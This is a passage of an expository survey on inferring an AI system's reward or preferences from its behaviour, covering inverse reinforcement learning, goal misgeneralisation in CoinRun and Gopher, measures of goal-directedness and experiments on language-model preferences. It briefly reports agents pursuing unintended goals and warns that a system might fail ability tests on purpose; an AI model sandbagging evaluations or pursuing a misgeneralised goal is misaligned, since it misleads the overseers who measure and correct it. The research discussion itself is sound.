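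Ng and his co-authors proved that shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged in every environment with the same γ. In their proof, the extra reward depends on the move the robot actually makes. The shaped reward in the example fails when someone crosses the wires because the observer attached the extra reward to a room and a button, which is safe only while the button leads to the same place.

### When two environments are barely different

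In theory, any difference of the right kind between environments is enough to identify the reward, but with finite data an observer can only find rewards that fit approximately. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states, where the true reward is 0 in the first and 1 in the second. In one environment the actions have no effect, and in the other they have almost none. The two environments satisfy the mathematical condition for identification, yet the true reward with its sign reversed fits both policies almost as well as the true reward itself. In a third environment, where the system can choose whether to stay in the second state, it leaves that state 34% of the time with the true reward and 64% of the time with the reversed one.

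They therefore measure how different two environments are. Each environment has a set of reward changes that do not affect behaviour there, and the measure is the angle between the two sets (ignoring constants, which never affect behaviour). Their bound on the error in a new environment is proportional to 1/sin²(θ/2), so halving a small angle θ makes the bound about four times as large. In a test on a grid with wind, they recovered a single reward from two systems, one facing a north wind and the other an east wind. The recovered reward worked better in new environments when the wind was stronger, because stronger wind made the two environments more different.

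There is also a proof that a reward recovered from one environment works approximately in others that are similar enough. So an observer who only needs to predict a robot's behaviour in slightly different buildings may not need to observe it in a second environment.

### Assumptions that replace a second environment

If the observer assumes that the reward depends only on the state, one environment can be enough. For the robot, the reward per press must then be zero, so *w* = 1. Cao and colleagues work out when this succeeds in general. It fails, for example, if the states always alternate between day and night. Adding 1 to every daytime reward and subtracting 1/γ from every night-time reward then leaves behaviour unchanged, because the discounted loss each night cancels the gain from the day before. The assumption may also be wrong. A robot that likes pressing the kitchen button would produce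 the same data, and the observer would conclude that it likes the kitchen.

A known deadline can also help, as it did for controllers. The robot's last press before its task ends can't affect any later reward. At that point, a robot that likes being in the kitchen presses each button half the time, while one that likes the button itself still presses that button 73% of the time. Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for rewards that stay the same over time, if the system can reach every state and its actions have sufficiently varied effects.

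If the reward can change from step to step, a deadline is no longer enough to identify it, because there is an unknown for every state at every step. Shehab and colleagues choose the reward that fits the behaviour with the fewest changes, and give an algorithm that finds it quickly. This is a sensible default if preferences change rarely, but it will overlook real changes whenever a steadier reward also fits.

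Economists often fix the reward of one action in advance. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions a general form of this, in which it is enough to know one policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. Fixing an action's reward is a claim about what the system wants, not just a choice of unit, and the claim can be wrong. Suppose the observer of the robot sets the reward for pressing the hall button to zero in both rooms. That forces *w* to be 0, so the observer will wrongly predict that the robot goes to the kitchen only 27% of the time once the wires are crossed.

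### How many observations it takes

If the observer knows *d* features of each situation, such as the room and the battery level, and assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of them, the task is to estimate *d* weights. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) also assume that the environment is known, that the system uses entropy regularisation and that no two sets of weights lead to the same behaviour. The squared error in the estimated weights then shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of independent runs. Earlier bounds on the mismatch between the recovered policy and the system's own shrank only in proportion to 1/√*n*, so cutting the error to a tenth took a hundred times as many runs, compared with about ten times as many under the new bound.

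The paper also proves a lower bound of the same order for environments with no randomness, so no method can do much better there. If the system does not maximise any weighted sum of the features, the method still converges, but only to the weights that come closest.

Without a list of features, the observer can first estimate the policy and then infer the reward from it. Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, do this from one long run of *N* steps, with γ and λ known. Among the rewards that fit the policy, they pick the one with the smallest average square over the situations the system visits. If *d* numbers describe the state and the system's values do not change too steeply with them, the squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to *N*^(−2/(2+*d*)). Halving the squared error takes about four times as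 much data when *d* = 2 and 64 times as much when *d* = 10. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent, which holds even if the observer knows the right potential.

With more data, this method's estimate converges to the wrong reward. For the robot, it converges to *w* = 0.2, which means 0.2 for each minute in the kitchen and 0.4 for each press. With crossed wires, that reward would send the robot to the kitchen 35% of the time instead of 73%.

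### Choosing from the middle

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, propose that an observer with no further data or assumptions average over the rewards that fit, because picking any one of them is risky and preparing for the worst one can be too cautious. They limit the rewards in the average so that no policy has an advantage before the observer sees any data. For a system with entropy regularisation that can reach every state, the average is log π(*a*|*s*), apart from scale. For a system that always takes the best action, the average in the states it visits is 1 for the action it takes and 0 for any other.

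The second case needs little data, because seeing each of these states once is enough. If the system visits ten states and reaches the rarest in 5% of its runs, about 106 runs recover the average exactly with 95% confidence. The guarantee for random policies requires far more data. For the robot, it requires nearly 200,000 runs to estimate every value of log π to within 0.1, even if every run visits both rooms. Ordinary sampling theory suggests that about 1,000 visits to each room would be enough, so the guarantee is very loose here.

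The average is the robot's *w* = 0 reward function, which rewards only pressing the kitchen button. If the wires were crossed, a robot with this reward would keep pressing that button and end up in the hall. Lazzati and Metelli found the same thing when they reversed the arrow controls on a ten-by-ten grid. Their method mostly repeated the original actions, even though these now moved the agent in the opposite direction. The average is a reasonable compromise for someone who knows nothing else, but it copies what the system did and shows little about what the system was trying to achieve.

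### Using the reward somewhere else

*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) studies how errors in a recovered reward carry over to a new environment. It assumes that both environments share one reward, that the observed expert is optimal with entropy regularisation, and that the data cover the relevant situations in both environments. The method fixes part of the reward in advance, as economists do, and estimates the value of each action in the new environment. The bound on the squared error has a part for each environment, which shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of observations from that environment.

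Hao and colleagues recover the reward and plan with it jointly, instead of one after the other, so that errors in the estimated reward do less damage to the plan. They tested this on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and eight possible treatments, using 2,500 simulated patients from the old environment and 25,000 from the new one. The average squared error in the value of states fell from 83 to 7. But better value estimates don't help much if they rarely change which action looks best, and the loss from following the resulting treatment policy barely changed, from 0.171 to 0.168.

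An observer can do better by choosing where to watch the system. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed set of environments and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features. Its method first tries each environment in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. After *n* runs, the loss from using the recovered reward in any of these environments is at most roughly proportional to 1/*n*. In other environments, there can be a further error from parts of the reward that don't affect behaviour anywhere in the original set, and more data from that set can't remove it.

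In a test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 runs as going through the mazes in turn did with 100. This version often chose mazes with no solution, which are useless for testing skill but can be good for learning about preferences. If walls block every goal but leave room to move, the system wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the places it can reach.

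### CoinRun

The best-known practical example comes from the video game CoinRun. In 2022 Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues reported training agents to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The researchers called this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agents kept their skills in the new situation but pursued a different goal from the one in training.

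A reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end agree on every training level. Training therefore could not determine which goal the agents learned, and nobody could have found out by watching them on those levels. The two rewards differ only in situations that never arose in training, such as a coin in the middle of a level, so this ambiguity is not due to reward shaping. Moving the coin gives the agent a new choice, with the coin in one direction and the end of the level in another. When the researchers put the coin in random places in a small share of the training levels, the agents became less likely to miss it.

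The same thing can happen with a language model. Later in 2022, Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind gave a model called Gopher examples of sums with exactly two unknown quantities, whose values it had to ask for before working out the answer. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, it often asked a pointless question, such as what the value of 6 was. The examples were consistent both with asking only when necessary and with always asking at least once.

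In more recent experiments, Villin and colleagues recovered rewards from 100 runs in small artificial environments and tested them in 1,000 new ones. Their method did better with a varied set of environments to choose from, with a worst-case loss of 0.14, compared with 0.24 for a reward recovered from a single environment. Copying the system's actions from one environment, without recovering a reward, gave a loss of 0.20, which was also lower than the loss for the single-environment reward.

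## What an observer has to assume about outcomes, menus and competence

The observer who inferred the cleaning robot's reward assumed that the robot cared only about rooms and buttons, knew where each button led, and chose the better button more often than the worse one. Anyone who infers a preference from behaviour has to make these three kinds of assumption, about which outcomes matter to the system, which options it believes are on the menu, and how well it chooses. Every policy maximises some utility function if the observer doesn't limit which outcomes matter, and the same behaviour can fit every possible ranking if the observer leaves out either of the other two assumptions.

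### A utility function for every policy

In 2018 Rohin Shah used a simple construction to argue that calling a system a utility maximiser need not tell us anything about it:

1. A utility function may depend on a system's whole history, meaning everything it has observed and done, and on its next action.
2. For any policy that always takes the same action after the same history, we can define a utility function that pays 1 when the system takes that action and 0 when it does anything else.
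3. A system that follows the policy earns 1 at every step. A system that departs from it earns 0 at least once, so the policy maximises this utility.

If a task can end early, a system might gain by departing from the policy once to keep the task going. To prevent this, the utility has to stay at 0 after the first departure.

The construction works for any behaviour, including that of a robot that only twitches. The system that picks A over B, B over C and C over A maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to each of those picks. Even the money pump does not show that this system is making a mistake, since the system may value the sequence of swaps more than the three payments.

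Shah was responding to a common argument that an advanced AI system must maximise expected utility, because otherwise others could exploit it, and will therefore pursue goals in the world in dangerous ways. He thinks people may well build AI systems with goals, but that no theorem about consistent choice implies that advanced AI will have them.

An observer can restrict what utility depends on. If it depends only on the task, no utility function fits the cyclic picks. Earlier sections made this assumption whenever they treated A as the same option on every menu, but it can be wrong. A system that dislikes doing the same task twice in a row will alternate between A and B if it is repeatedly offered both, and an observer who assumes that only the task matters will conclude that the system is indifferent. Shah notes that utilities over snapshots of the world leave out some things people care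 about. Utilities over whole histories can depend on anything that happens, so they can fit any behaviour.

One commenter objected that training rules out the strange cases. If training scores a system on later results, it penalises going round in circles, so the system is unlikely to end up strongly preferring circular trades. This is a good reason to expect trained systems to care about outcomes, but it depends on knowing how the system was made, which an observer with only a list of its choices does not know.

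### Goals that are simpler than the behaviour

Another reply allows utility to depend on anything, but accepts a utility function only if it makes the behaviour easier to describe. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* proposes that a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts its behaviour works by treating it as a maximiser. A program that prints "twitch" over and over predicts the twitching robot perfectly. A program that models the world and works out which action maximises Shah's utility function would be longer and no more accurate. But working out which move would win does help to predict what a chess program will play.

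The same post suggests a looser test, which is whether treating the system as a maximiser is the best way for *you* to predict it. Shah replied that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something. On this test, goal-directedness depends partly on what the observer knows.

Michele Campolo's version compares the length of the goal's description with the size of the environment. In a maze with four possible moves from each square, a policy table that lists a move for every square takes 200 bits for 100 squares and 20,000 bits for 10,000. "Reward reaching the exit", together with a training method, takes the same number of bits in both mazes. A short description that still works in larger environments is therefore a sign of a goal. Shah pointed out that this is not enough, because "always take action A" is also short. Campolo agreed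 that such a system is not goal-directed, since it does nothing to ensure it can keep taking action A. Another commenter suggested ruling it out because its goal concerns only its own output. Campolo found this distinction useful here, but did not think that every goal has to concern the outside world.

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, asks instead how much simpler the goal is than any policy that achieves it equally well. For a given goal and set of beliefs, her measure is

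*g* = complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well − complexity of the goal − complexity of the beliefs

A system's score is the highest *g* that any combination of goal and beliefs gives it. Shah's utility function is about as complex as the policy it was built from, so it gives a *g* of about zero. The rule "always take action A" also scores low, because no goal can be much simpler than the rule.

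Kosoy's main version measures complexity by computing time and memory as well as program length, because length alone is not enough. One commenter on Campolo's proposal imagined a chess system in which the code that recognises checkmate takes 100 bytes, the training program 50,000 bytes and the trained network a billion bytes. If only length counts, the network is no more complex than the training program, because running that program will eventually produce it. If time and memory also count, the chess system can score highly, because winning is easy to define but playing well takes a great deal of stored knowledge or computation.

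The measure is hard to use because finding the simplest policy that does as well would mean searching through an enormous number of programs. A high score also does not show that the observer has identified the goal. Kosoy conjectured that if two goals both give a system a high enough score, a policy that is best for one must be nearly best for the other. She later wrote that her formal statement of the conjecture was probably false, though another version might hold.

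### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) offers an easier measure to calculate, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. The observer proposes a utility function and predicts the system's actions with the softmax rule, using the temperature that fits best. The score is the average log-probability this prediction gives to the system's actual actions, minus the average for a uniform guess.

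Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction also gives that move a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and one that moves at random scores zero.

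This measure avoids Shah's construction only if the observer leaves the system's own actions out of the utility function. If utility can depend on them, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards its own text output would not be very informative. The observer has to name something that the text affects, such as whether a user buys a product. If the system's real goal concerns something the observer did not think to measure, the score can be misleadingly low.

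A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because predictable avoidance raises the score as much as predictable pursuit. The observer can fix this by giving a negative score to any system that does worse than random.

A high score can also point to the wrong goal. In one experiment, an agent had to cross a small grid without falling off a cliff, and the researchers widened the goal from one square to as many as four. The agent's score for the true goal fell, because more policies did well and success was weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach the goal. The score stayed higher when the researchers searched for the utility function that fitted best, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked as if it wanted only those.

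Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, see this as a general problem. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or only to stop being hungry, and a tennis player may want to win or to win quickly. Any goal can be made more specific. They also point out that the measure treats the mouse as the only agent. If two mice compete for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

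Their conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively seems too strong. Once an observer has said which outcomes count as the same, the score is a fact about the system and its environment, and offering the mouse different foods would distinguish between many of the rival goals. But they are right that the observer has to choose the list of outcomes and can't learn it by watching the mouse.

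### Menus that the system may misread

Even when the list of outcomes is agreed, a system can only choose from the menu as it understands it. *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an AI system for the most interesting economics paper on political polarisation. The system has a broader idea of economics than the user and recommends a paper from a political science journal.

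They represent this with an *interpretation operator*, which turns each menu *S* into another set of options, *I*(*S*). The system picks its highest-ranked option from *I*(*S*), which may leave out options on the menu and include others that are not on it. The observer sees *S* and the pick, but not *I*(*S*). If a system picks A from {A, B}, it may rank A above B, or it may not have noticed B.

If the only restriction on the operator is that it stays within the menu, an observer can't learn anything about the ranking from the picks. The system might consider only the option it picks, and then the steady, cyclic and middle picks from the first section would each fit all six rankings.

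Kops and Tsakas therefore assume *monotonicity*, which means that adding options to a menu never removes anything from its interpretation. The observer can then infer that the system ranks *x* above *y* if it picks *y* from one menu and *x* from a larger menu that contains the first. Suppose the system picks B from {B} and A from {A, B}. It must consider B when offered {B}, so by monotonicity it also considers B when offered {A, B}. Since it picks A from that menu, it must rank A above B.

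The *no-shifted-cycles* condition requires that comparisons of this kind never form a cycle. Kops and Tsakas prove that picks satisfy it if and only if some ranking and some monotone interpretation explain them, so the theory is testable. If a system picks each task when that task is the only one on offer, misreading cannot explain the cyclic picks or the middle picks, because both produce a cycle.

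Passing the test still does not identify the ranking. In one of their examples, which has three options, the picks show only that the first ranks above the second, so the third could be anywhere in the ranking. We can build a similar case with our tasks for a user who ranks them A, B, C. The last column shows how the picks would change if the system ranked the tasks C, A, B and read every menu correctly.

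| Menu | User's choice | System's pick | Pick if it ranks C first and reads correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | A | A | A |
| {B} | B | B | B |
| {C} | C | B | C |
| {A, B} | A | A | A |
| {A, C} | A | A | C |
| {B, C} | B | B | C |
| {A, B, C} | A | A | C |

The system's picks fit the rankings A, B, C; A, C, B; and C, A, B. Under the last ranking, it would like C best but never recognise it, because it reads C as B. Its recommendations would still suit the user on every menu with two or more tasks, even though C is the user's least favourite. If a developer then corrected the misreading, the system would start recommending C whenever it was available, which would be worse for this user.

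The pick from {C} is the warning sign. Earlier sections ignored one-option menus because they leave nothing to choose, but here they show whether the system recognises each option. If the system had picked C from {C}, the seven picks would have identified the ranking A, B, C.

A stronger assumption, *double monotonicity*, always makes the ranking identifiable. It requires that the system's interpretation of one menu contains its interpretation of another exactly when the first menu contains the second. Kops and Tsakas prove that such a system can only swap options one for one, for example by reading A as B, B as C and C as A. Offering each option alone reveals the swaps, and offering pairs then reveals the ranking. The system in the table breaks this assumption because it reads both B and C as B.

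Double monotonicity does not make the recommendations usable. A system with the three swaps above and the ranking A, B, C would pick A from {B, C}, because it interprets that menu as {C, A}. To rule this out, the observer must also assume that interpreting a menu twice gives the same result as interpreting it once. This assumption excludes all swaps, so the system must choose in the ordinary way from the menu it was offered.

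A language model's choices from one-option menus may not be a good test of its understanding, because it can repeat the label "C" without understanding the task. Having the model carry out the task it picked, as Wang and colleagues did, is a better check.

### A perfect maximiser and a perfect minimiser

An observer who knows which outcomes matter to the system, and that the system reads every menu correctly, still has to decide which of its choices are mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) studies this problem for people, whose choices are often biased in systematic ways. The paper splits a person's policy into a reward function *R* and a *planner* *p*, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and biases.

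A planner can ignore its reward function and always output the same policy, so any policy is compatible with any reward function. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward function. Someone who wants to help the person could also do great harm, because whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible choice could.

One cleaning robot gets a reward of 1 for each minute in the kitchen and is a perfect maximiser, while another gets −1 for each minute there and is a perfect minimiser. They behave identically in every building, going to the kitchen and staying there. Crossing the wires separated the rewards in the previous section, but it does not help here because each robot would find its new way to the kitchen.

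Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can calculate the policy from them, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
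2. Several absurd pairs are almost that simple. One has a reward of zero and a planner that just follows the policy. Another has Shah's utility function and a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
3. A reasonable pair contains more information, because it also determines which choices are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed what people would pay for goods. A reasonable pair has to state the size of this effect for every product.
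4. The absurd pairs are therefore simpler than the reasonable one.
5. Reversing the sign of the reward and swapping maximising for minimising adds almost nothing to the length of a description, so simplicity cannot tell a reward from its opposite.

The principle still fails if it counts computing time as well as length, because the planner that just follows the policy takes no longer to run than the policy does.

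### Whether simplicity might be enough

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, replied that the third step shows only that the reasonable pair is complex, not that anything simpler generates the same behaviour. Suppose the shortest program that produces a person's behaviour works by combining their desires with their way of planning. The absurd pairs are built from the policy, so each would have to contain that program plus a few extra symbols. The reasonable pair would then be the simplest.

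He also thinks the same argument would show that Occam's razor is useless in physics, a conclusion few people accept. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and some of those pairs are absurd too, such as an empty universe with a law that lists everything that will ever happen.

Armstrong answered with an analogy to compressed files. A file that unpacks into a picture plus a second, complicated picture must be larger than a file that unpacks into the first picture alone, unless the second picture is easy to work out from the first. The first picture stands for the policy and the second for the list of a person's mistakes. Nobody has found a simple way to derive the mistakes from the policy. Kokotajlo objected that Armstrong was assuming what he needed to prove, since a simple way might exist.

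Kokotajlo seems right on this point. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the reasonable pair is more complex, and failing to find a simple derivation is weak evidence that none exists. But Kokotajlo's hypothesis is also unproven. It requires the shortest description of a person to divide neatly into desires and planning, which he doubts.

The reversed reward is harder to dismiss. Kokotajlo notes that one can add a double negation to any theory, and that Occam's razor still favours the version without it. Each extra bit usually halves an explanation's prior probability, so if the negations added ten bits, the simpler version would be about 1,000 times more likely. But which version is simpler depends on the language of the description. Engineers usually describe controllers as minimising a cost function, and "minimise time outside the kitchen" is no longer than "maximise time in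 the kitchen". Both versions make the same predictions, so the choice between them would not matter in physics, but here a helper who got the sign wrong would keep the robot out of the kitchen.

The problem is smaller if a preference is just a stable disposition to choose. Both robots are disposed to choose the kitchen, so both prefer it. An observer needs to rule out the reversed reward only to learn what is good for the robot, or what the robot represents internally as good.

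Mistakes remain a problem even on this definition. Wang and colleagues removed position bias from their estimates because they assumed that a model which keeps picking the first task on a list does not prefer first place. That is very plausible, but a model that did prefer first place would make the same picks. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because the assumptions define what counts as choosing well.

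### What training and internals can add

An observer can often look inside an AI system, and Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker example to show why this could help. Alice has a strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his is even stronger. She calls instead of folding, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win and have concluded from his confidence that he will.

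If Alice were a computer program, the observer could read the code to see whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. This works only if a variable called "chance of winning" represents that chance. In a neural network the variables have no names, so researchers have to work out what each pattern of activity represents.

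Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move to a goal square on a grid. The model made more wrong moves on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. This pattern suggests limited skill more than a different goal.

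Some of its other mistakes were harder to interpret. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. These moves could come from a reward only for reaching the goal and a planner that gets distracted by keys, or from a reward that also includes collecting keys and a planner that doesn't get distracted.

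The researchers then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict facts about the grid from the network's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map showing approximately where the model and the goal were, and the model's actions were broadly consistent with it. An observer can therefore compare a move with both the goal's actual position and the position where the model seems to place it. If the model heads for the wrong square because its map is wrong, its mistaken beliefs explain the move without the observer having to assume a different goal. A probe shows that the network contains information, but does not show that the network uses it to choose moves. It also leaves open how specific the goal is, a problem that Rajcic and Søgaard say affects work on internals as much as work on behaviour.

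An observer can also measure competence separately. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method by Tom Everitt and colleagues that first tests a model's abilities in controlled settings, then calculates how well it could do on a task with those abilities. If the model does worse than this estimate, lack of skill is a poor explanation. The method assumes the model tries equally hard in the ability tests, but Arghal and colleagues warn that a system with the wrong goals might fail a test on purpose.

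Knowing the training reward rules out some strange goals, but not the one that the CoinRun agents learned. Developers can still train further copies in more varied environments, but nobody can repeat a person's upbringing under different conditions.

The table lists the main assumptions, what the observer gains from each and how to look for evidence that it is wrong.

| Assumption | What it buys | How to check it |
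|---|---|---|
| Only certain outcomes matter | Cycles and reversals count as evidence against a ranking | Change something that should not matter, such as the order of the list or the previous task |
| The goal is simpler than the behaviour | Excludes utility functions that merely copy the policy | See whether the same short goal predicts choices in larger or unfamiliar environments |
| Larger menus keep everything the system saw in smaller ones | Part of the ranking | Look for shifted cycles |
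| The system at most swaps options one for one | The whole ranking, and the swaps | Offer each option alone, and have the system carry out its pick |
| The system chooses well, apart from mistakes of a known kind | Separates preferences from errors | Measure its abilities separately, and use probes to see whether false beliefs explain its errors |

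## What experiments on language models have identified

In most experiments on the preferences of language models, researchers write a list of options, show a model pairs from the list, fit scores to its picks and check whether the scores predict anything else. For options, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (*Utility Engineering*, 2025) used events, such as an asteroid hitting the Earth or the model receiving a kayak. Wang and colleagues used questions and tasks from real jobs, while Zhou and Ackerman used lives saved and government policies. Slama, Souly and colleagues (*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, 2026) used possible recipients of donations. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, 2026) asked models to choose among three medical decisions, instead of between two options, and to give probabilities.

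| Experiment | Options | Pairs observed | Repeats | Model fitted | Accuracy of the fit | What the researchers inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | 500 events | Number not stated, out of 124,750 | 10, using both orders | Thurstone | Rises with capability on held-out pairs | Utilities over states of the world |
| Wang and colleagues (questions) | 200 | 900 of 19,900 (4.5%) | 1, in random order | Bradley–Terry with a term for position | Held-out accuracy not reported | Preferences among ten kinds of question |
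| Zhou and Ackerman | 136–168 in each of four domains | Typically a third to a half | 1 in each order | Thurstone | 94.4% on held-out pairs | One ranking per domain |
| Slama and colleagues | 72 recipients | All 2,556 | 5, using both orders | Elo ratings | Correlation of 0.91–0.92 with rankings the models wrote out directly | One ranking of recipients |
| Yamin and colleagues | 3 decisions per patient | Does not apply | 1 | Logit model with costs for errors | 61–82%, on the decisions used for fitting | Relative costs of errors |

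### Ranking states of the world

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 models which of two states of the world they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They began with random pairs in which every state appeared equally often. After fitting utilities to the answers, they repeatedly added pairs of states that had close fitted utilities and had appeared in few comparisons. This gave more accurate utilities than the same number of random pairs. Their version of Thurstone's model also lets the amount of noise differ between states, so it is more flexible than the equal-noise models that Chawla and colleagues tested.

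More capable models gave more coherent answers. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three events formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a random chooser. In more capable models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models gave their highest-utility answer more than 60% of the time.

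The paper concludes that value systems emerge as models grow. But many of these events are easy to rank, since almost everyone puts $500,000 above $10 and both above an asteroid impact. If weaker models misread more of the questions, coherence would rise with capability even if preferences stayed the same. Coherence can also reflect factual knowledge rather than values, since a model with accurate population figures for 50 cities would rank them by size without any cycles.

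The best-known results are the *exchange rates* between lives in different countries. For each country X, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving *N* people there:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

"Utility Engineering" then calculated how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another, and found that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. If two countries have the same slope *a*, the exchange rate is exp(Δ*b*/*a*), where Δ*b* is the difference between their values of *b*. A difference of 0.5 gives a rate of 1.6 when the slope is 1, but 12 when the slope is 0.2. An extreme rate can therefore mean that the model strongly favours one country, or that its utility depends little on how many people are saved.

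### Close calls, option order and wording

When two options were close in value, some models picked the same letter whichever option came first. GPT-4o, for instance, always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car. In either order, it took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues argue that always answering "A" is a learned way of expressing indifference. Their evidence is that averaging the picks from the two orders makes the utilities fit much better.

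A simple bias towards "A" would produce the same pattern, because it would decide close choices but rarely affect those where one option is much better. The two explanations imply the same preferred option but different strengths of preference. Suppose one option's utility advantage adds 1 to the log-odds of picking it, and listing either option first adds 3 to the log-odds of picking that option. The model then picks the better option 98% of the time when it comes first and 12% when it comes second. The average is 55%, which implies a utility difference of only 0.2. Averaging the log-odds instead of the picks gives the correct difference of 1. If the model is instead expressing indifference, the 55% average is about right.

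Presenting both orders is now standard practice, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes, but it cannot show whether a model would rather not choose. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested this with GPT-4o and the countries from the exchange-rate study. GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but chose "No preference" for every pair when the scale had a neutral midpoint.

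This seriously weakens the claim that GPT-4o values some nationalities more than others, but doesn't quite refute it, because models may have learned in training that "no preference" is the acceptable answer to such questions. An observer could find out more by keeping the neutral option and changing the number of people to be saved. If GPT-4o values one Japanese life as much as ten American lives, it should choose to save one Japanese person over five Americans even when it can answer "no preference".

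Neutral answers are common in other experiments too. *Mind the Gap* (2026) allowed 24 models to answer "equal preference" or "depends" when stating preferences, and the models gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. A forced choice turns these answers into picks, so the fitted ranking orders options that the model might have declined to rank.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini hardly changed across seven languages, different labels, typing errors and long passages of unrelated software code. *Randomness, Not Representation* found that reversing an answer scale, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved survey answers by more than the typical difference between countries. These findings are compatible because a correlation across hundreds of very different events depends mostly on the large gaps between them. It can stay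 high while many of the close choices change, and claims about nationalities depend on those close choices.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose tasks and then carry them out. In one experiment, each model chose between two amounts of the same work, one twice as long as the other. Three kinds of work were tedious, such as converting numbers to Roman numerals, and three were creative, such as writing crossword clues. Each model made 150 choices for each kind of work.

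When tasks had the same length of output, the models generally chose the shorter version more often if the work was tedious. This difference grew with capability, clearly among models that always reason before answering (a correlation of 0.83) and less clearly among those that don't (0.58, with a *p*-value of 0.10). This is some of the better evidence for a task preference because a general liking for short answers cannot explain a difference between two kinds of work of equal length. The researchers also did not have to place unlike tasks on one scale.

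In a second experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. There were 20 questions in each of ten categories, including troubleshooting, relationship advice and ethical judgment. The researchers divided the questions into 20 groups, each with one question from every category. They gave each model all 45 pairs within each group, 900 in total, but no pairs between groups.

No comparisons link the groups, so the scores of individual questions in different groups are not identified relative to each other. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that only *regularisation*, a penalty on large scores, connects the groups. The penalty makes the scores in each group average zero, so a group of ten dull questions would have the same average as ten fascinating ones. This affects all 19,000 pairs of questions from different groups, or 95.5% of the possible pairs. The models saw only the other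 4.5%, in which both questions come from the same group.

The category scores don't have this problem. Every group contains one question from each category, so adding points to a whole group raises all ten category averages equally and leaves the differences between them unchanged. Each difference is also based on 20 direct comparisons. To compare single questions from different groups, the researchers could have linked the groups with 19 more pairs, although a precise comparison would have taken more.

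Nearly every model's favourite category was "leisure", which the researchers created by letting models write whatever they liked, then having a model invent questions that would lead to similar texts. Concept explanation and troubleshooting came next, while product recommendations and ethical judgments scored badly with all 20 models. The gap between the top and bottom categories was typically over 600 Elo points, which means a model picks the top category over the bottom one about 97% of the time. But only the leisure questions were written by a model, so the models might have been responding to something else about them.

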